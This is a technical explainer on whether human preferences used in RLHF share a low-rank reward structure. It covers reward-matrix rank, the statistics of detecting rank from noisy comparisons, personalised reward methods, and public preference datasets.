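# Do human preferences share a low-rank reward structure? The evidence and what depends on it

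## People's preferences as mixtures of a few shared reward functions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. The standard version fits a single reward function, which assigns a number to each prompt and response, to everyone's judgements together. But people disagree about how long, warm or technical an answer should be, and a growing body of theoretical work studies how to learn a separate reward function for each person. Few people supply enough judgements to fit such a function from scratch, so much of this work assumes that each person's reward function is a weighted mix of a few functions shared by everyone. Only the weights then have to be estimated for a new person. In linear algebra terms, this assumption means that preferences have low rank. Whether real people's preferences have this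 structure is an empirical question.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

In a comparison, one person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from some 1,500 people in 75 countries. A participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so it was worth checking. The participant preferred the second, longer answer, but we can't tell from the choice alone whether accuracy, length or caution decided it.

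The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden reward *r(x, y)*, and that the chance of choosing one response over another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(the person prefers *y₁* to *y₂*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r(x, y₁)* − *r(x, y₂)*]))

The gap equals the log-odds of the choice, so a gap of zero gives a 50% chance, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. Fitting a reward model means searching for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

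The formula depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't affect the person's choices, and we can't learn a reward's absolute level from comparisons. Doubling every reward keeps the ranking of responses the same but makes the person's choices more consistent.

A reward function also takes as input a list of numbers, called features and written φ(*x, y*), that a language model computes from a prompt and response. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The simplest reward model is linear. Its reward is the weighted sum θ·φ(*x, y*), where the vector θ holds one weight per feature. The difference in reward between two responses is then θ multiplied by the difference in their features, so fitting the model reduces to logistic regression on feature differences. If a feature never differs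 between the paired responses, the comparisons carry no information about its weight.

### The reward matrix and its rank

The setup so far treats all raters alike. If the dataset records who made each comparison, each rater can have their own coefficient vector, and stacking these vectors as rows gives the reward matrix. Its rank is the smallest number of shared reward functions that can be mixed to produce every rater's reward exactly. The shared subspace is the set of all mixtures of these functions.

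For example, suppose responses have three features (length, warmth and technical detail) and four raters have the coefficient vectors below. All four compare the same two responses. The first is one unit longer and one unit less warm than the second, and equally technical, so the feature difference is (1, −1, 0). For rater A, the reward gap is 2×1 + 0×(−1) + 1×0 = 2.

| Rater | Length | Warmth | Technical detail | Reward gap | Chance of choosing the first response |
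|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 12% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| D | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

The four raters have different preferences, but C's weights are half of A's plus half of B's, and D's are half of A's minus half of B's. All four reward functions are therefore combinations of A's and B's, so the matrix has rank two although it has three columns. The shared subspace is a plane on which the weight for technical detail equals the average of the other two.

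A fifth rater, E = (0, 0, 1), cares only about technical detail. No mix of A and B gives that vector, because any mix with zero weight on length and warmth also has zero weight on detail. Adding E raises the rank to three, the maximum for three features, so the raters' preferences no longer share a low-rank structure.

A and B span the plane, but so do C and D, since A = C + D and B = C − D. The population can therefore be described as having a common taste (C) plus one axis of disagreement, long against warm (D), or as having two opposed tastes (A and B) with people in between. Both descriptions give identical rewards. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that comparisons can identify the subspace and each person's reward within it, but not the individual basis functions. A label such as "conciseness"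 on one function of a fitted model therefore partly reflects the choice of basis.

### Exact and approximate low rank

Exact rank is sensitive to noise, since estimation error alone would push the four raters slightly off their plane and raise the rank to three. Singular values give a graded measure. They show how far the rows of a matrix extend along a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction in which they extend most. Listed in descending order, they form the spectrum. For raters A to D, the singular values are 3, 2.45 and 0, and the zero means the rank is exactly two. Adding rater E changes them to 3.06, 2.45 and 0.80.

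The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of all squared coefficients, here 16. The third direction contributes 0.64 of that, or 4%. So the five raters have exact rank three and approximate rank two, and the 4% is the spectral tail, the variation left over after the first two dimensions. The tail can be spread very unevenly, so an approximation that fits a population well overall can still fit a few of its members badly. Here, the best two-dimensional approximation discards 61% of E's squared coefficients and less than a third of one per cent of anyone else's.

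Approximate low rank is also common in large datasets of many kinds. A matrix filled at random almost surely has full rank, but *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?* (2017) offers an explanation for why real ones are often close to low rank. Suppose each row and each column has a bounded hidden variable, possibly with many dimensions, and each entry is a suitably smooth function of the row's and column's variables. If the matrix is large enough, a low-rank matrix can closely approximate every entry. Finding that a large table of people's rewards is approximately low-rank would therefore not by itself prove that a few psychological factors produced it.

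### What the assumption saves

The model appeals to theorists mostly because it needs far fewer parameters. Fitting a separate reward function with 4,096 features for each of 1,000 raters takes about 4.1 million coefficients. With eight shared reward functions, the total falls to about 41,000, including everyone's weights. The reduction is proportionally larger for an unseen user, someone whose comparisons were not used to learn the shared functions, who needs only eight weights instead of 4,096 coefficients. Fitting those weights is again logistic regression, with the scores from the shared functions (the reward basis) as features.

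The toy example shows how few questions this might take. Let a newcomer's reward be *s* times C plus *t* times D. On the pair with feature difference (1, −1, 0), the log-odds of the newcomer's choice are 2*t*. On a pair that differs only by one unit of technical detail, the log-odds are *s*. Answers to these two kinds of question are therefore enough to estimate both weights, which give predictions for every other pair. The newcomer would have to answer each kind several times because choices are noisy, but there are only two unknowns regardless of the number of features.

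Now suppose the newcomer is E. E is indifferent on the first pair and picks the more technical response on the second 73% of the time, just as C does. The fit therefore returns *s* = 1 and *t* = 0, which makes E identical to C. It predicts that E will choose a longer but otherwise equal response 73% of the time, even though E does not care about length. More questions of the same two kinds would only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

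Several groups have built on the assumption. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) multiplies a shared representation by a short personal vector. It proves error bounds on the condition that true rewards have exactly this form and that the raters' vectors cover all of its dimensions. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) uses a low-rank matrix to derive a person's weights from background information such as age or education. Three more methods appeared in 2025: LoRe, in *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025); PReF, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025); and reward-feature models, in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025).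 The reward-features paper describes all three as concurrent proposals of the same architecture. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) keeps the shared functions and adds a measure of uncertainty about each user's weights.

In this literature the mixing is linear, but the shared functions may be computed by a neural network and depend on the text in complicated ways. PReF and reward-feature models allow negative weights, whereas LoRe requires non-negative weights that add up to one. Under LoRe's rule, mixing A and B can still produce C, their average, but not D, so raters A to D would need three basis functions even though their rank is two. The number of functions in a fitted model is therefore not always the rank of the preferences it describes.

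These papers give rather thin reasons for expecting low rank. Shenfeld and colleagues cite a five-factor model of musical taste. Lee and colleagues appeal to empirical findings that a few latent factors govern preferences, but one of the works they cite, by Park and colleagues, assumes this structure.

### Full agreement and discrete types

Low rank is easy to confuse with two older, much stronger assumptions about raters, both of which are special cases of it. The first, used in single-reward models, is that everyone agrees. The second is that people fall into a few types and that everyone within a type agrees completely.

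If everyone agrees, all rows of the reward matrix are identical, so the matrix has rank one and every user has the same weight. Barreto and colleagues illustrate the problem with assuming full agreement using a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer displeases the same 49% every time, while drawing answers in proportion to their popularity displeases everyone about half the time. The same problem arises with raters A and B. Their average chance of choosing the first response in the table's pair is exactly 50%, so a single-reward model fitted to both of them on that pair would score the responses as equal, even though neither rater is close to indifferent.

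However, the matrix can have rank one even when raters disagree. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each rater has a rationality parameter, a number that multiplies a common reward and makes some raters' choices more consistent than others'. The rows then differ in length but point in the same direction. Lee and colleagues show that when this parameter is linear in a rater's background information, the result is a matrix of rank one. If weights may be negative, rank one can even accommodate two people with exactly opposite tastes. For example, a single reward function can describe both rater D and someone with the vector (−1, 1, 0).

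Another approach assumes that people fall into types. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) sorts annotators into clusters and learns one reward model for each, as a compromise between one model for all and one per person. Park and colleagues, who analyse clustering alongside their personal vectors, find that more clusters match individuals more closely but make each cluster's reward harder to estimate. With *M* types, the matrix has at most *M* distinct rows, so its rank is at most *M*. The shared reward functions are the types' rewards, and each person's user weights are one for their own type and zero for the others. Lee and colleagues use this formulation. Assuming types restricts the rank only when there are few types compared with features, or when the types' rewards are themselves mixtures of one another.

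Low rank does not imply that people fall into a few types. A population spread evenly across the plane through A and B would have rank two but no types. The difference matters for anyone who falls between groups. A system limited to types A and B has to assign C to one of them, and for the pair in the table it will predict 88% or 12% when the true probability is 50%. A mixture can give C the correct reward even if no earlier rater shared it. A low-rank model can also beat a single-reward model simply because raters differ, whether they form a few types, a continuum of mixtures, or a population like the five raters above, whose exact rank is as high as the features allow.

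## How the rank of human preferences could be measured, and what can mislead

The ranks in the five-rater example were calculated from the coefficient vectors, which no dataset contains. Researchers see only choices, often just a few from each rater, and estimating the rank from those choices can give a number that is too high or too low.

### Four objects called "low-rank preferences"

"The rank of human preferences" can refer to four objects. The log-odds matrix has one row per rater and one column per pair of responses, and each cell holds the log-odds that the rater picks the first response. The reward matrix holds the raters' coefficient vectors. The covariance of feature differences describes only the responses, by measuring how much paired responses differ in each feature and which features differ together. The fourth object is lists of the reasons people give for their choices.

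When rewards are linear in the features, the log-odds matrix *L* is the reward matrix Θ multiplied by a table *X* of feature differences, which has one row per pair:

*L* = Θ*X*ᵀ, so rank(*L*) ≤ min(rank(Θ), rank(*X*))

The rank of *X* is the number of independent ways in which the paired responses differ. The log-odds matrix can't have a higher rank than *X*, whatever the raters prefer. For instance, raters A to E have a reward matrix of rank three. If they see only pairs that differ in length and warmth, the log-odds matrix has rank two, and E, who cares only about technical detail, seems to have no preferences. If the pairs differ only in length, the rank falls to one.

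Language models tend to give similar answers to the same prompt, so this ceiling may be low in real datasets. A low-rank model fitted to such data can still predict choices among responses of the same kind, but it may fail when a new language model's responses differ in ways the old ones did not.

The number of reasons on a list can be higher or lower than the rank. A list of 21 categories may describe far fewer dimensions, because two reasons count as one dimension if every rater weighs them in the same proportion, or if the two always vary together across the responses. A single word such as "clear" can also cover several dimensions if people mean different things by it.

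### Removing the shared reward

A reward common to everyone fills one dimension. If people mostly agree, we should therefore expect one dominant dimension, and finding it is no evidence about the structure of their disagreement. To study disagreement, an analyst has to subtract the average over raters from each column of the log-odds matrix. For raters A, B and C, the average is C's row. Subtracting it leaves D's row for A, the negative of D's row for B, and zeros for C, so their disagreement has rank one even though their preferences have rank two.

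Skipping this step can hide nearly all of the disagreement. Suppose the shared reward contributes log-odds with a typical size of 1, while personal departures from it have a typical size of 0.3 and spread evenly over 50 dimensions. The shared reward, which is a single dimension, then accounts for 1/1.09, or 92%, of the squared log-odds, even though people disagree along 50 dimensions.

In other fields too, the strongest factor may be obvious and the weaker ones more interesting. *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (Owen and Wang, 2015) gives three examples of such a strong factor: overall size in measurements of animals, ability in students' test answers, and the market as a whole in stock returns.

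Subtracting the average reward doesn't remove differences in decisiveness. If three raters have the same reward multiplied by 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the subtraction leaves −0.5, 0 and 0.5 times that reward. This remainder has rank one even though all three raters put the responses in the same order. An axis of disagreement parallel to the shared reward may therefore reflect only how consistently people choose.

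### From probabilities to log-odds

The low-rank assumption applies to log-odds, and the logistic curve that turns log-odds into probabilities doesn't preserve rank. Suppose two raters have the same taste but rater B is twice as decisive as rater A, and both judge two pairs, one with twice the reward gap of the other. If rater A's log-odds are 1 and 2, rater B's are 2 and 4, and the matrix has rank one. The probabilities are 73% and 88% for rater A, and 88% and 98% for rater B. Measured from 50%, these are 23, 38, 38 and 48 points. For rank one, the last figure would have to be 38²/23, or about 63 points, which would put the probability above 100%. The probabilities therefore have rank two, although the second dimension accounts for only 0.3% of their squared distance from 50%.

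The distortion grows when people are decisive. Suppose many raters differ only in how long they like answers to be, and their preferences are spread evenly along a line. Each of many pairs has a cut-off on that line, also evenly spread. Raters above the cut-off always choose the longer response, and raters below it always choose the shorter one. Once the average across raters is subtracted, the log-odds have rank one. But when the choices are centred in the same way, their squared singular values fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first dimension holds 61% of the variation, the second 15% and the third 7%. It takes twelve dimensions to reach 95%, so someone who analysed the choices directly would find a dozen dimensions of taste even though the raters differ in only one.

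Fitting the log-odds avoids this error. In PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues factorise the table of yes-or-no answers directly only to get starting values, then search for the low-rank log-odds that make the answers most probable. But this method assumes a logistic curve, and if people's choices follow a different one, the misfit can show up as extra dimensions.

### How many answers each rater must give

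If each rater supplies one comparison, the data contain only the population's average choice on each pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats these averages as the basic information in comparison data, however the data arose. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that these averages don't determine even the average reward. For example, if 90% of raters have log-odds of 1 of choosing the first response and 10% have log-odds of −9, the average log-odds is zero, yet 66% choose the first response. The same percentage would choose it if everyone had log-odds of 0.65.

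Collecting one answer from each rater can't determine the rank, however many raters there are. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with a population in which half the raters have coefficient vector β and the other half have −β. Together they choose each option in every pair exactly 50% of the time. The same would happen if all raters were indifferent, or if they split into opposed camps along 50 unrelated directions. These three populations have ranks of one, zero and 50, but one answer per rater can't distinguish them.

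Asking the same rater twice helps separate lasting disagreement from noise. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that two different raters disagree more often than one rater disagrees with themselves, and that the gap measures persistent differences exactly. For example, suppose a population is split equally between raters like A and B, who choose the first response in the earlier table's pair 88% and 12% of the time. Two raters drawn at random disagree 50% of the time, but a single rater asked twice gives different answers only 21% of the time. If everyone were indifferent, both figures would be 50%. The result assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given their taste. If raters remember their first answer and repeat it, some noise will be counted as lasting disagreement.

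Repeated judgments of one pair show that people differ, but the rank depends on how differences on one pair correlate with differences on another, so the same rater has to judge different pairs. Under the same independence condition, and if raters receive pairs at random, the covariance between answers to two pairs reflects only lasting differences between raters. In principle, two answers each from enough raters would be sufficient to estimate the covariances between all the pairs, but longer sessions use raters more efficiently. Among 500 pairs there are 124,750 covariances, and a rater who gives two answers contributes to one of them, while a rater who gives 50 contributes to 1,225.

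Raters can also be asked to choose among three responses at a time. Suppose half the raters like long answers and half like short ones, and each rater's reward is 2 for their favourite length, 0 for the middle length and −2 for the other extreme. Only 12% will pick the middle answer, whereas indifferent raters would pick it a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics that one three-way choice per person identifies the whole distribution of coefficient vectors, provided the features vary enough and raters' tastes are unrelated to the responses they see. They tested this on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. With one two-way choice per user, their method predicted the preferences of the two opposed personalities with 52% and 55% accuracy. One three-way choice raised both to 58%, compared with 76% and 77% for models trained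 with the true personality labels.

The most direct method is to learn each rater's coefficient vector separately. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this works once a rater's comparisons vary in as many independent directions as there are features. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so each rater would need to make at least 4,096 comparisons, and more than that to average out the noise.

Pooling raters doesn't automatically avoid this requirement. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) studies people who each have an ideal item and prefer items closer to it, under a shared measure of distance. In the terms used here, each person's reward is a common part plus a personal linear part of unrestricted rank. For almost any set of items in *d* dimensions, *d* or fewer comparisons per user give no information about the shared distance measure, even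 if infinitely many users report exactly how much closer one item is than the other. This is because each user adds *d* unknowns, the coordinates of their ideal item, which can be chosen to fit *d* answers under any distance measure.

The theorem concerns the shared distance rather than the rank of the personal parts, but it shows why a large crowd cannot make up for too few answers per person when the analyst assumes nothing about individuals. In the proof, however, each user's alternative ideal is chosen to fit the pairs that user saw. Assigning pairs to users at random would rule that out, so the covariance approach can in principle work with two answers per person.

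If the items lie in a subspace of *r* dimensions, Wang and colleagues need only *r* + 1 exact answers from each of *r*(*r* + 1)/2 users to learn the distance within that subspace. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly finds that learning all users' scores together greatly reduces the comparisons needed from each user, assuming that a few hidden features describe every item. Both results assume the kind of structure whose existence is in question here, and the small amount of data these methods need may not be enough to show that the assumption is wrong.

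### How much noise can hide

Yes-or-no choices are noisy even with many answers per rater, and noise alone produces a range of singular values. A table of coin flips has full rank, with singular values that fall smoothly from a maximum towards zero. A real factor is visible only if its singular value exceeds that maximum.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, work out when noise hides a factor. They add a low-rank signal to an *n* × *m* matrix of independent Gaussian noise with variance 1/*m* in each cell, and let the matrix grow. A factor stands out from the noise in the combined matrix's singular values only if its own singular value exceeds (*n*/*m*)^(1/4). Below this threshold, the leading singular value is what noise alone would produce, and its singular vectors are unrelated to the factor.

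To apply the result to *n* raters and *m* pairs, score each choice as 1 or 0. When the odds are near even, the noise in a score has a standard deviation of 0.5. A factor that shifts choice probabilities by a typical amount δ (the root mean square over all cells) has a singular value of δ√(*nm*). After rescaling the noise, the condition becomes

δ > 0.5 / (*nm*)^(1/4)

With 500 raters and 500 pairs, (*nm*)^(1/4) is 22.4, so a factor is detectable only if it shifts choices by about 2.2 percentage points. Detecting an effect this small requires all 250,000 comparisons. If the dataset contains only a random fraction *f* of the cells, the analyst might subtract 0.5 from each score and fill the gaps with zeros. The signal is then multiplied by *f* but the noise only by √*f*, so the threshold is multiplied by 1/√*f*. At 1% of cells, or five comparisons per rater, it is about 22 points. With a factor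 of that size, the chance of choosing a given response would typically be 28% for some raters and 72% for others.

The threshold also limits how many factors can be visible. Probabilities lie at most 50 points from even odds, so the squared shifts of all factors can't add up to more than 0.25. With 1% of cells observed, each visible factor accounts for at least 0.05 of that, so at most five can be visible, including the shared reward. Saade, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2015), in *Matrix Completion from Fewer Entries*, get a similar count for numerical entries without noise. Their method detects a rank of *r* in an *n* × *m* table from about *r*√(*nm*) entries, times a constant that approaches one as the rank grows. For a square table, that is roughly *r* entries per rater.

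The threshold also depends on how researchers divide a fixed number of comparisons among raters and pairs. With 25,000 comparisons, it is 7.1 points if 500 raters each judge a random tenth of 500 pairs, and 4.0 points if about 158 raters all judge the same 158 pairs.

These figures are idealised. Real answers are not Gaussian, their noise shrinks as raters become more decisive, and some raters answer far more often than others. The formula also assumes very large matrices with many entries per row, and five is very few. Saade and colleagues note that in very sparse tables the ordinary singular value decomposition produces large spurious values, concentrated on a few rows or columns, so 22 points is probably optimistic for that method. However, the calculation treats all pairs as unrelated. A reward model that uses the text can apply what it learns from one pair to similar ones, so it may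 detect weaker factors.

### What a curve of accuracy against rank shows

A common way to choose the number of shared reward functions is to fit models with one, two, three and more, and plot each model's accuracy on comparisons left out of the fitting. The best point on the curve, or the elbow where it flattens, shows the rank that is useful with that amount of data, which is easy to mistake for the rank of human preferences.

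Owen and Wang explain the difference by sorting factors by strength. Undetectable factors lie below the noise threshold. Harmful factors lie above it, but including them makes predictions worse because their direction can't be estimated well enough from the data. Stronger factors improve predictions. Under Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formulas for a square matrix, a factor at 1.2 times the threshold is detectable, but the squared overlap between its estimated and true directions is only 31%, so most of what it adds to the model is noise.

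*The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (2013) calculates where including a factor starts to pay. For square matrices the noise ends at a singular value of 2, in standard units, while the best cut-off is 4/√3, or about 2.31. In terms of the factor's true strength, it must be √3 times the detection threshold. For 500 raters and 500 pairs, this gives the following minimum shifts in choice probabilities:

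| Cells observed | Comparisons per rater | Shift needed to detect a factor | Shift needed to improve predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 2.2 points | 3.9 points |
| 25% | 125 | 4.5 points | 7.7 points |
| 10% | 50 | 7.1 points | 12.2 points |
| 1% | 5 | 22.4 points | 38.7 points |

Suppose people disagree along ten dimensions, each of which shifts choices by 5 points. If every cell is observed, all ten dimensions improve predictions, and the curve should peak at ten. If a quarter of the cells are observed, the dimensions can be detected, but including them makes predictions worse. If a tenth are observed, the dimensions can't be detected. In the last two cases the best model has no personal dimensions, even though the people haven't changed. The elbow at six dimensions that Shenfeld and colleagues found with simulated users needs the same caution, although their model shares information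 across pairs, so the thresholds in the table don't carry over directly.

An elbow can mislead even when data are plentiful. Owen and Wang warn that strong factors may produce a clear bend in the spectrum that leaves out weaker but still useful factors. Their own method, which estimates the useful rank rather than the true one, hides a block of rows and columns together and predicts it from the rest of the table. In one set of simulations, it picked the best-predicting rank 52% of the time, and 75% of the time on the larger matrices. It was the most reliable of the six methods they compared.

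The result also depends on which data the analyst holds out, so a low-rank model could pass one test and fail another. Holding out some comparisons from each rater tests whether the user weights are accurate. Holding out entire raters tests whether the reward basis covers other people's tastes, and holding out kinds of response tests whether the basis extends beyond the variation in the training pairs.

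### Checks against chance

A basic check is to randomly reassign the answers for each pair among the raters who judged it. This preserves the pair's vote share, and with it the shared reward, but breaks any link between a rater's answers to different pairs. If a personalised model predicts held-out choices equally well before and after the shuffle, its advantage over a single-reward model doesn't come from stable individual tastes. When each pair has only one rater, there are no answers to swap, so the analyst would first have to fit a shared reward and then shuffle what it leaves unexplained.

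Passing this test shows that raters differ consistently, but not in how many ways or why. Someone who habitually picks whichever response appears first would also pass, unless the researchers randomise the order.

Parallel analysis uses the shuffle to estimate the number of dimensions. As Owen and Wang describe it, the method shuffles the data many times and records the eigenvalues each time. It keeps the first factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled first eigenvalues, then tests the second factor against the shuffled second eigenvalues, and so on until a factor fails. An older version uses simulated Gaussian noise instead of shuffled data. The method works well in practice but has no theoretical guarantee, and it counts only factors strong enough to be distinguished from noise. A strong first factor can also mask weaker ones, because the shuffled columns keep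 the variance it caused.

Effective rank summarises a whole spectrum in one number. One version, the participation ratio, divides the square of the sum of the squared singular values by the sum of their fourth powers, so *k* equally strong dimensions give exactly *k*. Another counts the dimensions needed to reach 95% of the variation. For raters A to E, whose exact rank is three, the two measures give 2.06 and 2. For the choices of the raters who differed only in the answer length they preferred, they give 2.5 and 12. For a fully observed table of 500 × 500 coin flips, centred at 50%, they give about 250 and 300. An effective rank computed from raw choices therefore means little unless it is compared with its value on shuffled data.

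The number of raters also caps the result. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) applied the participation ratio to ratings of language models' answers in Indian languages, with three raters per answer. They caution that the ratio can't exceed three, so it describes disagreement within a panel of three and not the full dimensionality of human judgement. They also computed the 95% measure across the scoring criteria. The human scores reached the maximum on both benchmarks, four on one and three on the other, so the results don't show how much higher the measure would go with more criteria.

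A further check is to repeat the analysis while adding raters, more varied responses and more comparisons per rater. If the estimated rank keeps rising, the earlier figure reflected the size of the dataset. If it levels off well below the number of raters, the number of comparisons per rater and the number of ways the responses differ, that would be much stronger evidence that preferences themselves have low rank.

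## Preference datasets with many identified raters

To measure the rank of human preferences directly, researchers would ideally have hundreds of people judge the same few hundred pairs of responses. The responses would differ in many ways, and each person would judge some pairs twice to show how noisy their choices are. None of the main public datasets has all of these properties. Some have many raters but hardly any shared pairs, and the only one in which every rater judged every item contains safety ratings instead of comparisons.

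### Raters who see different responses

PRISM, the source of the earlier example about the South African president, has a wide range of raters but almost no overlap in what they rated. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In the opening turn, up to four models answered the participant's prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses to rate in each later turn.

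Participants wrote their own prompts, so in a table with one row per rater and one column per set of responses, nearly every column would have only one filled cell. Researchers therefore can't compare two raters' choices directly. They have to use a reward model that treats similar texts as comparable, so any rank they find depends partly on that model's features.

PRISM's responses also vary less than the number of models suggests. Of its 27,172 turns, 19,161 (71%) came after the opening turn and offered two samples from the same model. Kirk and colleagues report that these responses were more alike in style and content than the opening ones, and that their scores were closer. They also told every model to keep to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings, but length is the most common source of disagreement in two other datasets.

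OpenAI's Reddit TL;DR dataset, released in 2020, contains about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts, each labelled with the ID of the worker who made it. By contrast, only a few dozen workers took part, so the busiest supplied enough comparisons to estimate their individual tastes fairly well. But data from a few dozen people can reveal at most a few dozen dimensions of preference, and people have less to disagree about when judging summaries than when judging open conversation. OpenAI also coached the workers towards its researchers' idea of a good summary, which probably reduced disagreement further.

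### Raters who judge the same responses

Community Alignment, from Meta, is the largest public dataset with both identified raters and shared prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026) collected its 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters picked their favourite of four responses in each turn and were told to rely only on their own opinion. The median rater completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons. Some conversations opened with a prompt from a prepared list, and 2,582 of these prompts have at least ten raters each. Raters wrote all later prompts themselves, so the overlap occurs only in opening turns.

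The overlap between raters is therefore smaller than it looks from the totals. The median rater has 26 conversations, whose opening turns cover at most 1% of the 2,582 shared prompts. Raters saw prompts only in their own language, so it is fairer to compare them within a language. If the shared prompts divide evenly among the five languages, each has about 516, and the median rater covers at most 5% of them. France and Italy each have just over 500 raters. For a table of about 500 raters and 516 prompts, the threshold formula from the previous section implies that a dimension of taste would have to shift choices by about 10 percentage points to be distinguishable from noise. This is only a rough estimate, because the formula assumes two-way choices.

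MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have fewer raters per item but many more shared items. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, who could also declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, who scored both responses from 1 to 5. The original releases of both datasets included only combined labels, and HelpSteer2's left out the pairs with the most disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual labels, including those for the omitted pairs. The individual labels are useful for studying rank only if they show which ones came from the same person.

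Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 judgements on each of 500 response pairs for their Infinity-Chat dataset. The dimensions of disagreement that can be detected in these 12,500 judgements depend on how many people made them. If the same 25 people judged every pair, a dimension that shifted choices by 4.7 points would be detectable, but there could be at most 24 dimensions. If 500 people judged 25 pairs each, there could be far more dimensions, but each would need to shift choices by 10 points to be detectable.

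The most complete table comes from DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot replies. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 conversations. They removed 19 raters for poor work, which leaves 104 complete rows and a threshold of about 3.6 points. A second part of the dataset has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States.

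DICES raters judged one reply at a time, however, and the conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. Ratings of single replies also reflect each rater's general strictness, which would add a dimension to the table but cancels out when one person compares two responses. Aroyo and colleagues treated giving every conversation the same label as one sign of poor work. This is reasonable, but it could exclude a few people who sincerely found everything safe.

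| Dataset | Raters | Judgements per rater | Raters per item | How much the responses differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Median 19 | Almost always 1 | Several models in opening turns, one model later; 50-word limit |
| Reddit TL;DR | A few dozen | Hundreds on average | Usually 1 | Short summaries of the same post |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median 67 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | One model, prompted to express diverse values |
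| MultiPref | — | About 40,000 in all | 4 | Often in length and format |
| HelpSteer2 | — | 36,000 to 60,000 in all | 3–5 | Often in length and format |
| Infinity-Chat | At least 25 | 12,500 in all | 25 | Alternative answers to open-ended prompts |
| DICES-350 | 123 | 350 | 123 | Single replies to provocative users |
| DICES-990 | 173 | About 340 to 400 on average | 60–70 | Single replies to provocative users |

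### How alike language models' responses are

The last column of the table matters because people can't show a preference for something that no response offers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied this problem by giving the same prompts to 21 language models and 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of five countries.

The study used two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and diversity.

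The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast, each with four responses from Meta's Llama 3.3. One response was the model's default answer, and the researchers chose the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a single value dimension. The dimension was one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions for 70% of the prompts, and gender roles or individualism for the rest. Each participant chose a favourite response to each of 20 prompts. To place people on each dimension, the researchers scored each choice as 0 for the traditional or survival end, 0.5 for the middle and 1 for the other end, then averaged each person's scores.

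In every country, scores clustered around the middle but spread into all four combinations of values. The distributions looked similar across countries, so most of the variation was between people in the same country.

The models, by contrast, all gave similar answers. GPT-4o judged which way each model's answer leaned relative to the middle response. On responses that the researchers had labelled themselves, it agreed with their labels 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. The models matched 41% of human preferences in the sense that only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. The models' answers were a little more varied in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values.

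The 41% figure probably overstates the gap between people and models, because it excludes every case where a participant chose the default answer. Participants did so 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India. Including these choices moved people's scores towards self-expression, though many people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

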